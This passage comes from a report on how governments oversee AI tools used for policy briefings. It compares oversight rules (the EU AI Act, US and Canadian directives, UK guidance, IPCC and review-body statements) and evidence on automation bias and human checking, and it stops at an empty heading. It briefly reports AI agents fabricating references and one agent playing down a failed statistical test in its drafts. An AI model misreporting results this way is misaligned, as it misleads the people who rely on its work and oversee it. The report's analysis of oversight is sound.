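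A more serious limitation is that the results are the users' own impressions. Nobody counted the errors in the tools' output, and no second group answered the same queries without AI. Users rated the tools highly for speed, but nobody measured the time saved. The research assistant would have cost £4,500 a year for ten people. Even a small saving of time might justify that, but the pilot cannot show whether the tool saved any. The ratings rose during the pilot, but with ten people, an average rise of 0.4 requires only four of them to add one point each. The researchers may also have simply become better at using the tools.

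The pilot also used older models, such as GPT-4 in the chat assistant, so it probably underestimates what current tools can do. Its finding that the tools were most useful for early exploration is plausible, but a ministry should not conclude that current tools would fail at everything else. To find out, it would have to repeat the test, this time with graded answers and a comparison group.

### What the IPCC briefing says AI cannot do

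Some people would rule out certain tasks whatever the test results. IPCC's *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems, Workshop on Methods of Assessment* (2026) lists seven limits of AI, including that it cannot assign confidence ratings. The steering committee members who wrote the briefing believe that all seven are inherent and that incremental improvement will not remove them.

The list covers quite different kinds of limit, and a better model would help with some of them more than others.

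| According to the briefing, AI cannot | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|
| Replace expert judgement on scientific quality | Partly, since newer models detect many more flaws in data and analyses |
| Assess causation or resolve genuine scientific disagreement | Partly, but experts may disagree for reasons that the published studies cannot settle |
| Understand context beyond its training data | Partly. A search can supply newer papers, but not knowledge that nobody has written down |
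| Assign confidence or likelihood ratings | Partly, since newer models agree more closely with people on some of the judgements involved |
| Navigate questions about values | No, because the difficulty is who has the right to choose |
| Ensure that its own work is transparent and auditable | Not by itself. The developer has to keep records and people have to check them |
| Work without human direction | Perhaps, but a test in which people set every task cannot show it |

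*DISCERN* is evidence against the claim when it comes to scientific quality. GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored 39.8 overall, and GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, scored 78.1. On verifying analyses, which comes closest to judging whether a study's methods are sound, GPT-4.1 scored 36.0 and Claude Opus 5 scored 81.7. Part of the gap is because GPT-4.1 ran no code on 20 of 181 tasks that called for it. Even so, if the limit were built into the way LLMs work, scores should not have risen this much from one generation of models to the next.

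The current models are still far from reliable. Across all eight models, agents earned perfect scores in 60.8% of data-checking evaluations, 34.2% of analysis evaluations and 0.6% of hypothesis-forming evaluations. The last figure looks worse than it is, because a perfect score required a novel idea as well as sound reasoning. No human scientists took the test, so the results don't show how the models compare with experts.

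In *DISCERN*, Huang and colleagues also asked each model for a prediction, then showed it evidence that contradicted the prediction, some of it altered to do so. Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis in 92.3% of these cases, and GPT-6 Astra declined in all of them. Declining can be the right response, but a model that always declines hasn't shown that it can tell strong evidence from weak. In the invented case, this ability would matter if good new trials found that strips made nitrate pollution worse.

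The briefing's claim is much more convincing for questions about values. Even if a tool calculated perfectly what strips would cost farmers and how much they would improve the water, the minister would still have to decide whether the improvement was worth the cost. Voters can hold the minister responsible for that choice, which gives the minister a standing that no score on a scientific test could give a tool.

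### Why better output would not replace deliberation

Some work may be worth leaving to people even if a tool does it better. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues point out in *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* that the IPCC does more than summarise research. More than 700 selected authors worked on its latest full assessment and developed a shared understanding of the evidence by discussing it. Governments then approved the summaries line by line. Because they took part, they rarely dispute the findings when they negotiate climate agreements. Governments might have no reason to accept a summary written by an AI tool, even an excellent one.

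Buck and colleagues also expect AI to make agreement harder to maintain. Groups with a political agenda could use AI to produce rival assessments from the same literature. Two policymakers who asked a chatbot about melting permafrost could get slightly different answers, which would weaken the IPCC's role as the source of a single, stable account.

Buck and colleagues base their argument on thought experiments about four possible futures. They do not measure whether governments would trust an AI-written assessment less, and they warn against basing decisions on guesses about how the public will react. Agreement among people also doesn't make a finding true, and reaching it takes the IPCC years.

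The argument applies to the stage at which people settle what the evidence means, and much less to searching for studies or translating them, so it doesn't require a ban on AI either. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which non-native speakers of English needed 91% more time to read papers. Translation tools could help more of them take part in the deliberation, which would strengthen it.

Most ministry briefings involve little deliberation, so a more accurate tool would clearly improve them. But if farmers and water companies disputed the evidence in the invented case, the ministry could invite both sides to agree on which trials are relevant to the country's farms. The tool could find the trials for that meeting, but a better draft would not replace the meeting.

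### Permit, restrict or refuse

In the invented case, the ministry might reach these decisions:

| Task | Harm if wrong | Weight of the output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest search terms and explain the topic | Low, because the hydrologist can correct them | Low | Permit after a short test |
| Extract nitrate results from chosen trials | High, because a wrong figure could reach the minister | Medium, if a second analyst extracts a sample independently | Restrict to trials available in full text, and require a failure rate below 2% |
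| Draft judgements on the certainty of the evidence | High | Medium, if a reviewer rates the evidence before seeing the draft | Restrict to drafts, with the reviewer deciding the rating |
| Recommend whether to make strips compulsory | High | High | Refuse, because the choice depends on values |

A restriction should be specific enough for someone to notice when a user breaks it. An analyst restricted to "only trials available in full text" knows to stop when the tool has read just an abstract, but "use with caution" is too vague to follow.

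The decisions also need an expiry date, because the provider may replace the model behind the tool and new questions may differ from those in the test. The FDA warns that a model's performance can change when the data it receives no longer resemble the data it was trained on. The ministry can keep its test questions unpublished and rerun them whenever the model changes.

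## The human oversight arrangements that have been proposed

Once a ministry has decided which tasks a tool may do, people have to supervise it. Professional bodies, global scientific assessments and governments have proposed ways to organise this supervision. The proposals differ in who is responsible, what those people check and when, whether they can stop the tool or override its output, and whether compliance is mandatory. The binding rules mostly concern decisions about individuals, such as who gets a benefit or a job. A briefing on stream strips could therefore fall outside nearly all of these rules, even if it affected thousands of farms.

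### The joint statement on systematic reviews

In November 2025, four organisations that publish systematic reviews issued a joint position on AI. They were Cochrane and JBI (health), the Campbell Collaboration (social science) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence.

*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) holds review authors responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI and its effects on the findings. They have to show that a tool is methodologically sound and suits their review. They should make this case in the protocol, the plan they write before the review starts, taking into account who will use the review, how much error its conclusions can tolerate, and how the team could reduce the risk.

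Using AI can also reduce errors. In rapid reviews, often only one person screens the abstracts, and that person wrongly excludes an estimated 13% of relevant studies. Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second screener. In the invented case, a single screener would miss about eight of the 60 relevant studies. Suppose an AI tool misses 20% of them, and the team keeps any study that either screener accepts. If their errors are independent, both would miss only 0.13 × 0.20 = 2.6% of the relevant studies, or one or two. The real gain would probably be smaller, because both are more likely to miss a study with a vague abstract.

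Authors must declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". This covers choosing studies, extracting data, assessing bias, rating certainty and drafting text about the strength of the evidence. A reviewer who changes an AI-drafted rating must therefore still declare the use of AI. Authors generally don't need to declare AI used to correct spelling and grammar.

The statement also calls on developers to publish how their tools work, how they tested them, and what their limitations are. The four organisations cannot force companies to do this, but they have indirect leverage because authors will struggle to justify using a tool whose developer has published no evaluation. Authors can also look for independent evaluations or pilot the tool on their own review.

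### RAISE and the decision to hand over a task

The joint statement builds on the RAISE recommendations (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), which set out duties for reviewers, methodologists, organisations and developers. According to Thomas and Hair, more than 30 people from evidence-synthesis organisations around the world wrote the recommendations, after a survey that drew 164 responses. Nine of the 13 people who wrote the joint statement also worked on RAISE, so it is not an independent endorsement.

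RAISE includes a responsible handover framework that helps reviewers decide whether to give a task to a tool. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, divide it into five areas: the tool's purpose, the data behind it, its test results, the team's ability to use it, and its terms and documentation. The team then decides to proceed, proceed with extra safeguards, or not proceed. Reasons not to proceed include having no way to monitor or audit the output, relying only on the developer's own tests, and getting no answers to questions from the developer.

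Under RAISE, the form of human oversight depends on the task, and people do not always check every output. If AI drafts text or translates a search query, people verify the result. If it screens studies, extracts data or assesses quality, the review team must instead validate it by testing whether it performs well enough in their own review.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz give the example of a living review on climate and health, commissioned to inform national policy under time pressure. If the tool performed well enough, it could decide by itself which abstracts to exclude, as long as it flagged disagreements and people could audit every decision. Otherwise it would only make suggestions. If the tool made the decisions, the review authors would be responsible for exclusions that nobody had read, so the test and the pass mark they chose would matter a great deal. Cochrane points out that human reviewers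 make mistakes too, and that the acceptable error rate may differ between types of review.

These rules apply to people who write reviews for the four organisations. An editor could presumably reject a review whose authors failed to justify their use of AI, but no editor checks a ministry analyst's work before it reaches the minister. The rules may spread through other professional standards. In April 2026, the RAISE authors presented their guidance at a session in the US National Academies' project to update standards for systematic reviews in health care (National Academies, *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow*, 2026). They proposed that the new standards include author responsibility, proof that AI does not weaken the methods, full reporting and human oversight.

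### Global environmental assessments

The United Nations has had ten principles for the ethical use of AI throughout its organisations since 2022. The IPCC workshop briefing lists six of them, including avoiding harm, protecting privacy and using AI only where it is necessary and proportionate. Its omissions include the principle of human autonomy and oversight, under which UN bodies should leave people a meaningful role in decisions. The principles are too general to specify what an author should check or when, so each organisation has to write its own rules.

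The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) restricted the use of generative AI in the seventh edition of its Global Environment Outlook (GEO-7). Experts had to write the text, do the research and draw the graphics themselves, and could not paste AI-generated text into a manuscript. Any other use, such as searching the literature, needed UNEP's prior approval and had to be disclosed in the publication. UNEP could therefore stop a use before it began, but only if authors asked for approval. The systematic reviewers, by contrast, leave the decision to authors.

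Under the IPCC's guidance for its special report on climate change and cities, authors may use AI for searching, translating and organising data without asking for approval each time, if they document the use and verify the results. They should not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. They remain fully responsible for their text. A seven-page table colour-codes common uses as permitted, permitted with caution, or prohibited.

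Every chapter team must fill in a declaration of its AI use. The technical support units, the staff who assist the authors, plan to check all submitted material for AI use and plagiarism. Because AI detectors are imperfect, these checks could miss undeclared use. The briefing does not mention a penalty for a false declaration.

UNEP and the IPCC forbid AI-written text that the systematic reviewers' statement would allow if authors declared it. One possible reason is that governments have to accept IPCC reports, and a ban on AI-written conclusions is easier to explain to a suspicious government than an error rate. Buck and colleagues argue that the panel's choices about AI are sociopolitical as well as technical.

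The briefing also raises the question of how to keep authors from accepting AI output by default when they are short of time. Another of its concerns is that judgement could shift from subject experts to whoever is most comfortable with the tools. In the invented case, the hydrologist might defer to an analyst who knows the software well but has no practical experience of drainage.

The IPCC's guidance note comes from the leaders and staff of its working groups, while governments control the panel's formal procedures, which they last revised substantially in 2010–2011. In March 2026, governments left the next review of those procedures to future sessions, according to IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* (2026). In October, they agreed on a new process to ensure appropriate use of AI in the panel's work, according to an IPCC statement quoted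 in Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has put human oversight into law, but only for AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
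- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Companies that break these rules face fines. Each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

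These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws.

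Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, essential services, policing and migration, but not drafting policy briefings. Article 14 would therefore apply from December 2027 if the ministry in the invented case used AI to shortlist applicants for a hydrologist's job, but not if it used AI to summarise the evidence for a rule affecting every farm in the country.

The list does include one kind of advisory tool. A tool that helps a judge research facts and law, and apply the law to a case, is high-risk even though the judge makes the decision, but a tool that does similar research for a minister is not high-risk.

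A separate rule in Article 50 may affect reports that ministries publish. An organisation that uses AI to generate text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The exemption gives ministries a reason to have someone review the text, but Article 50 doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. The rule also doesn't cover confidential briefings.

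### The US memorandum M-25-21

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, issued memorandum M-25-21, replacing a memorandum from March 2024. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to services, or human health and safety. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

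Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it, and provide suitable oversight, with a fail-safe where feasible. People affected by a decision must be able to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using high-impact systems that don't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the requirements, with a written explanation.

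The memorandum could cover some policy advice. Nitrate in drinking water affects human health, so if a US agency relied mainly on an AI-drafted briefing to write a rule on stream strips, the briefing tool might count as high-impact. But the agency could reply that it also consulted farmers and hydrologists, so the briefing was not a principal basis for the rule. The agency makes the initial judgement itself. The memorandum binds agencies, but a later administration can replace it as easily as the current one replaced its predecessor's.

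### Canada's directive and its peer review

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. It took effect in 2019, and the Treasury Board amended it in June 2025. It covers systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on an immigration application.

A senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for completing an impact assessment before the system goes into use. The assessment gives the system a level from I to IV, depending on how serious and how reversible the effects of its decisions could be. At levels III and IV, a person has to make the final decision.

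The department must also have the system peer reviewed by at least one qualified expert at levels II and III, and by at least two at level IV. Reviewers can come from another government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist contractor. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before it starts using the system. The directive gives reviewers no veto, but publication lets the public see when a department ignores serious criticism.

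This procedure would suit the invented case well. An outside hydrologist could find that nobody had tested the tool on clay farms with drainage pipes, and the ministry would have to publish that finding. But general advice on whether strips work is not an administrative decision about a particular person or business, so the directive would not require a review.

### The UK's AI Playbook and Aqua Book

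The UK government's AI Playbook, from February 2025, sets out ten principles for officials who build, buy or use AI. One is to have meaningful human control at the right stages. Under this principle, teams should test a tool fully before launch, check it regularly afterwards and have a way to intervene. People should also validate any high-risk decision "influenced by AI", a phrase broad enough to cover policy advice. Where nobody can review each answer in time, as with a public chatbot, people have to exercise control at other stages. The Playbook is guidance and creates no new legal duty.

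The Aqua Book, the government's guide to producing sound analysis, is older than tools based on LLMs. It followed a costly failure in 2012, when the Department for Transport had to cancel a competition to run the West Coast railway line after finding errors in its analysis. A government-wide review of analytical models led to the guide, which the Treasury first published in 2015. It separates three roles:

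- The *commissioner* asks for the analysis, explains what decision it will inform, and makes sure it meets that need.
- The *analyst* does the work, checks it and records its limitations.
- The *assurer* makes sure that enough independent checking has taken place, and tells the commissioner about any remaining weaknesses.

In the invented case, the policy lead would be the commissioner, the person running the tool would be the analyst, and a hydrologist who had not worked on the draft could be the assurer. The tool would fill none of these roles, because it cannot be held accountable for the result. The amount of checking should match the risk.

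Separating the roles of analyst and assurer addresses a weakness in rules that rely on the author alone. An analyst who has spent a week on a briefing has reasons to believe it is right, and may not notice what the tool left out. The assurer can look at the work afresh, but their check may add little if they see only the finished briefing. In addition, the Aqua Book is guidance, and nobody can appeal on the grounds that a department failed to keep the roles separate.

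### Why policy advice falls through the gap

Only the UK guidance clearly covers the invented briefing, and it isn't legally binding. The US memorandum might cover it, while the EU's Article 14 and Canada's directive do not. Authors would have to follow the joint statement if the ministry published their systematic review with the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, but not if they put the same findings in a confidential note to the minister.

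The gap probably exists because lawmakers were responding to harm done to identifiable people. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty system can complain, appeal and attract press coverage. The harm from poor policy advice is harder to see. For example, farmers who had to plant useless strips might never learn that an AI tool had misread a trial.

#### The case for a law

An error in advice can do more damage than an error in a decision about one person. Suppose the invented ministry requires strips on 20,000 farms because of the 40% figure, which turns out to apply only to sandy soils. Many of the farmers would pay for strips that do little. The rights of appeal in the existing rules wouldn't help them, because none of them would have received an individual decision based on the tool's output.

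Professional guidance also depends on people choosing to follow it. In South Africa, the minister's office could have checked the references in the draft AI policy, but it trusted them. A legal duty to name a checker would at least have made it clear who was responsible. The EU's rule on AI tools for judges shows that lawmakers can regulate AI that only advises a decision-maker.

#### The case against

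Advice is hard to define without including almost everything an official reads. A law on any AI that influences policy could cover search engines and translation software. If the law covered only tools that provide the main basis for a decision, ministries could avoid it by claiming that the tool only helped.

Legal duties might also lead officials who fear penalties to hide their use of AI. Some of the US state legislators whom Crowley and colleagues interviewed already preferred not to say whether they used it. If officials hid their use, their colleagues would not know which drafts needed extra checks.

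Legislation is slow, too. The EU postponed its main high-risk duties by 16 months before they had started to apply. By contrast, the RAISE group published its first version in September 2024 and a second in the summer of 2025, and had updated the second twice by April 2026. Lawmakers would also struggle to set a maximum error rate when researchers haven't agreed on one.

Finally, ministers already answer to parliaments, auditors and courts. In the HHS case, a US judge blocked a policy after the plaintiffs' lawyer had checked the government's citations. This safeguard worked, but only after HHS had announced the policy, and only because someone had the money and legal standing to sue.

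#### A narrower rule

These objections are strong against a law that prescribes methods or error rates, but weaker against one that requires a named official to take responsibility and someone else to check the evidence before the decision, because neither duty depends on how the technology develops. Such a law could apply to decisions rather than tools, for example any major regulation for which AI had selected or summarised the evidence. Officials would then not have to work out whether a search engine counts as a decision-support tool.

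A government could also impose these duties on its own departments without new legislation, as Canada and the United States have done for other uses. Such rules would be quicker to introduce and easier to revise than a law, but they would also be easier to abandon, and people outside government might have no way to enforce them. A sensible first step would be to extend Canada's peer review to a few high-stakes policy questions and see whether the reviewers find errors, since a legal duty to check is worth having only if they do.

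### The arrangements compared

The UN principles are not in the table because they leave the details to each organisation.

| Arrangement | Who is responsible | What they check | When | Power to stop or override | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement and RAISE | The review's authors | Whether the tool is sound and suits the review | From the protocol onwards | Authors can reject the tool or its output | Only as a condition of publishing with the four organisations |
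| UNEP's GEO-7 guidance | The contributing experts | Whether AI-assisted work is accurate | UNEP approves each use beforehand | UNEP can refuse approval | Contributors to GEO-7 only |
| IPCC cities report | The chapter authors | Results of permitted AI tasks | During drafting, with a declaration for each chapter | Authors can discard output, and the guidance prohibits some uses | Declaration mandatory for authors of that report |
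| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The developer, and the people the user organisation assigns | Limits, abnormal behaviour and meaning of the output | By design, then throughout use | Override, reverse or stop | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest, but not for policy briefings |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency | Test results, likely effects and continuing performance | Before and during use | The agency must stop systems that don't comply | Federal agencies, and possibly for some policy advice |
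| Canada's directive | Usually an assistant deputy minister | Impact level, with outside review from level II | Mainly before use | A person decides at levels III and IV | Most federal departments, but not for general policy advice |
| UK AI Playbook | The team using the tool | Tests, live performance and high-risk decisions | Before launch and during use | The team should be able to intervene | No, but it covers policy advice |
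| UK Aqua Book | Commissioner, analyst and assurer | Fitness for purpose, accuracy and independent checks | From the request to the final result | The commissioner can reject the analysis | No, but it covers policy advice |

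## Whether human checking works, and how to organise it

All these arrangements rely on someone noticing when a tool is wrong. In the invented stream-strip case, six of the briefing's 40 claims lack full support from their sources. If the analyst who checks the draft catches half of them, three still reach the minister in a briefing that a person has officially reviewed.

### People with AI, compared with either alone

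*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

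| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
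| The same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI helped people a good deal. If scores follow a bell curve, the effect size (g = 0.64) means that the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people working alone. But on average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

A ministry that has already decided to use a tool needs to know whether a person would improve on the tool's output. In these experiments, that depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one, an AI classified 73% of bird images correctly, people classified 81%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed only 55%, and together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good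 at judging when to trust the AI.

In the invented case, this is a reason to have a hydrologist check whether the trials apply to farms with drainage pipes, and to leave unit conversions to software. It also means a check that helps today could do harm once the tool becomes better than the person checking it.

The averages are a poor guide to how any particular team will perform, because results varied widely between experiments. Most of the tasks involved choosing from a fixed list, and the experiments predate today's tools. An analyst checking a briefing can also open the cited trial, whereas someone judging a hotel review has nowhere to look up the answer. Checking against a source should work better than the averages suggest, although the meta-analysis didn't test this.

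Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Dividing the work in advance, so that people and AI each do the parts they are better at, seems more promising, but only three of the experiments tried it, and their average result (+0.22) could easily be due to chance.

### When officials trust the advice

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. An analyst who never looks for missing trials because the briefing mentions none makes this error. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. An analyst would make this error by keeping the 40% figure after reading a passage that reports 14%.

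Green cites research finding that London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. US judges have often made the opposite mistake with software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release, overriding its advice in order to detain people. In both cases the officials had the final say. Checking worked better in one US county, where child-welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that screens reports of neglect.

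An experiment with Dutch police officers helps explain why officials accept some advice and reject other advice. In *‘Just like I thought’*, the officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Officers who judge advice this way can correct a faulty recommendation, but a sound one is unlikely to change their minds when they are wrong.

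Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits existing beliefs. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, on behavioural research in public administration, lists this and automation bias among the risks of AI for civil servants, and calls for more research on how to use the tools safely.

Selective adherence would make some errors in the invented briefing much harder to catch than others. A reviewer who has promoted planted strips for years might accept an inflated 40% without reading the trial, but check a correct report that the strips failed line by line. Telling reviewers about the problem is unlikely to be enough. According to Green, automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

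### Human gates in AI-assisted social science

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a whole research process rather than single decisions. AI agents proposed a research question, analysed a dataset and drafted a paper. In the unconstrained version, an LLM wrote the code for the analysis, and the work moved from one stage to the next without anyone's approval. The constrained version had two additions:

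- Fixed, repeatable code prepared the data and calculated the results, while the LLM only reasoned and wrote.
- The work stopped at three *gates* until a person approved it. The gates covered the research question, the method for showing cause and effect, and publication.

Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran 100 times each, 25 times on each of four datasets. Three expert reviewers found at least one critical defect in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the constrained ones. Fabricated references and other inventions were the main failure in 21 unconstrained runs and three constrained ones. The gap in critical defects was widest on population registers from Qing-dynasty China (88% against 16%), which are probably rare in the model's training text.

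In these figures, a run that a person stopped at a gate didn't count as a failure. That makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research from being published, but it means a gatekeeper who rejected everything would have had a failure rate of zero. In the constrained version, 35% of runs fell short on the method for showing cause and effect, but only 16% counted as failures, presumably because people had stopped many of the others. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long the gatekeepers spent or how closely they looked. The reviewers were not supposed to know which version they were judging, but a record that ended with a refusal at a gate would have revealed it.

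Another 80 runs, 20 for each combination, tested the two additions separately. The table shows the failure rates.

| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the LLM | 45% | 70% |

The gates lowered the failure rate by an average of 20 percentage points across both rows, but with so few runs the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 41 points. Fixed code lowered it by 30 points, with a range of about 9 to 51. The evidence is therefore clearer for the code than for human attention, despite the paper's title.

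One run shows how automated checks and human review can work together. The AI agents proposed comparing rural and urban people to estimate how a Chinese health insurance scheme affected inflammation. A fixed statistical test showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began, which ruled out the comparison. The AI played this down in early drafts, but the person responsible for final approval saw the test result and refused to approve the paper. A ministry could likewise have software match every reference and copy every figure, so that its reviewers can start from reliable facts and spend their time on judgement.

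### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that such rules can do harm. His argument has three steps:

1. Governments adopt algorithms that people distrust, and promise that a person will catch the mistakes.
2. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one, and agencies often adopt an algorithm precisely because it predicts better than their staff.
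3. The promise therefore makes a flawed tool look safe without making it safe. It also moves the blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who operate it.

Green's example of the third step comes from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined the officers involved, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies that sold the system more responsible than the officers. He argues that if a tool needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

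He also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, which is useful only if the score changes some decisions. Yet it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

Green would keep people in the process. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why the algorithm is appropriate and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval.

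#### How far the argument applies to briefings

The second step is weaker for briefings than for the decisions Green wrote about. His 2021 paper mostly concerns predictions that nobody can check when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. But a reviewer can check a briefing's claim about a field trial against the trial itself. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined also show that people can add a lot where they know more than the AI.

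The design of the process also matters, as Green accepts. He calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question, and cites evidence that people do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The results from Zhu and colleagues also suggest that design matters, although much of their improvement came from the code.

The argument about blame is harder to answer because it would hold even if reviewers were good at their job. Suppose the ministry gives an analyst 30 minutes to check all 50 citations in the invented briefing, and an error gets through. The analyst signed the briefing, but whoever set the deadline made the error likely. The official who approves the tool should therefore also be responsible for giving reviewers enough time and showing that their checks work.

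Public approval would be slow, and a review panel can approve a tool without proper scrutiny, just as an analyst can. The process would not be worthwhile for a tool that only suggests search terms. But the demand for evidence is reasonable in almost any setting, and a ministry can meet it without new institutions by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one missed. If each reviewer catches half of the six unsupported claims and their misses are independent, each claim has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of getting past both, so 1.5 remain on average. If both reviewers miss the same claims, three remain, the same number as with one reviewer.

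Real reviewers probably fall in between, even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose three of the six are easy, so that each reviewer catches them 90% of the time, and three are hard, so that each catches them only 10% of the time. One reviewer still catches half on average. After both have finished, the expected number left is

3 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.46

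The second reviewer has removed only about half an error instead of one and a half. To do better, the ministry needs a second reviewer who can spot the hard errors more easily, perhaps a hydrologist if the first was a policy analyst. The second reviewer should also work from different sources, such as their own search for trials, and shouldn't see the first reviewer's notes.

Using another AI system to check a tool's output is cheaper than using a second person, but Pal and Mueller (2026) warn in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors of the systems they review.

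Having two reviewers list errors separately also helps the team estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds four errors and the second finds three, including two that the first also found. Together they have found five different errors. The second reviewer found two of the first reviewer's four, which suggests that the second reviewer detects about half of all errors. The three errors on the second list would then be half of a total of about six, so one is probably still in the briefing. This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

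### Before or after seeing the tool's answer

Reviewers who read the claim "strips reduced nitrate by 40%" before opening the trial tend to look for the number 40. They are more likely to notice that the result applies only to sandy soils if they open the trial and write down what it found before reading the claim. Writing down the findings first is a version of the preliminary decision that Green regards as promising.

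The order also matters for decisions about method. Zhu and colleagues placed their gates so that people approved the question and the method before they could see the results. In the invented case, the team would decide which kinds of trial to include before learning which ones favoured strips. Otherwise, officials who want the policy to go ahead could find reasons to drop the trials in which it failed.

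This takes longer because the reviewer repeats part of the tool's work. It makes sense for the few findings the minister will act on. For the rest, comparing the claim with the cited passage is enough.

### What to check, and where to stop the tool

When a tool produces more than people can read, they have to choose what to check. Pal and Mueller built software that helps experts choose, and applied it to 103 papers written by an autonomous AI system. An automated reviewer had scored the papers, and about three-quarters fell in a middle range that counted as acceptable. Pal and Mueller suggest checking borderline papers more closely than the rest. They didn't test whether this finds more errors, and the approach depends on the scores being right, because a badly wrong paper with a high score would get little attention.

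A ministry can reduce this danger by choosing which claims to check a second time according to the harm an error would do, rather than how doubtful they look, and adding a random sample of the others. In the hypothetical briefing, the analyst would check all 50 citations, and a second reviewer would then check the 12 behind the main findings plus ten chosen at random from the other 38. If the second reviewer finds several errors in the random ten, they should check the remaining 28 as well.

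Checking also takes less work if it happens before an error can spread. If the tool misreads one trial and eight claims use the figure, a reviewer who checks the extracted figures before the tool starts writing has to find the mistake only once, rather than eight times in the finished briefing. Good points for the tool to stop and wait for approval are after it has chosen the studies, after it has extracted the main figures, and before the briefing leaves the team.

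Asking people to approve too many actions can defeat the purpose of human checking. Fuchs and colleagues built an AI agent for scientists at European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany. The agent finds documentation and writes and runs analysis code on a computing cluster. They tried it in 13 one-hour sessions with staff. In the early sessions, it constantly asked for approval, even to read a file. The researchers concluded that it should ask only about sensitive actions, mainly editing and running code, so that people save their attention for critical decisions. They also recommend deciding in advance which actions need approval.

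Written instructions could not reliably enforce this because the agent's behaviour changed with the model and the wording, so Fuchs and colleagues recommend enforcing it with program code. For the invented briefing, the software would not start the draft until someone had approved the extracted figures. Someone who has already approved dozens of harmless actions is unlikely to read the next request carefully, but the study didn't measure whether people caught more mistakes when they had fewer requests to answer. Only staff tested the agent, not the visiting scientists it is meant for.

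### Planting errors to measure detection

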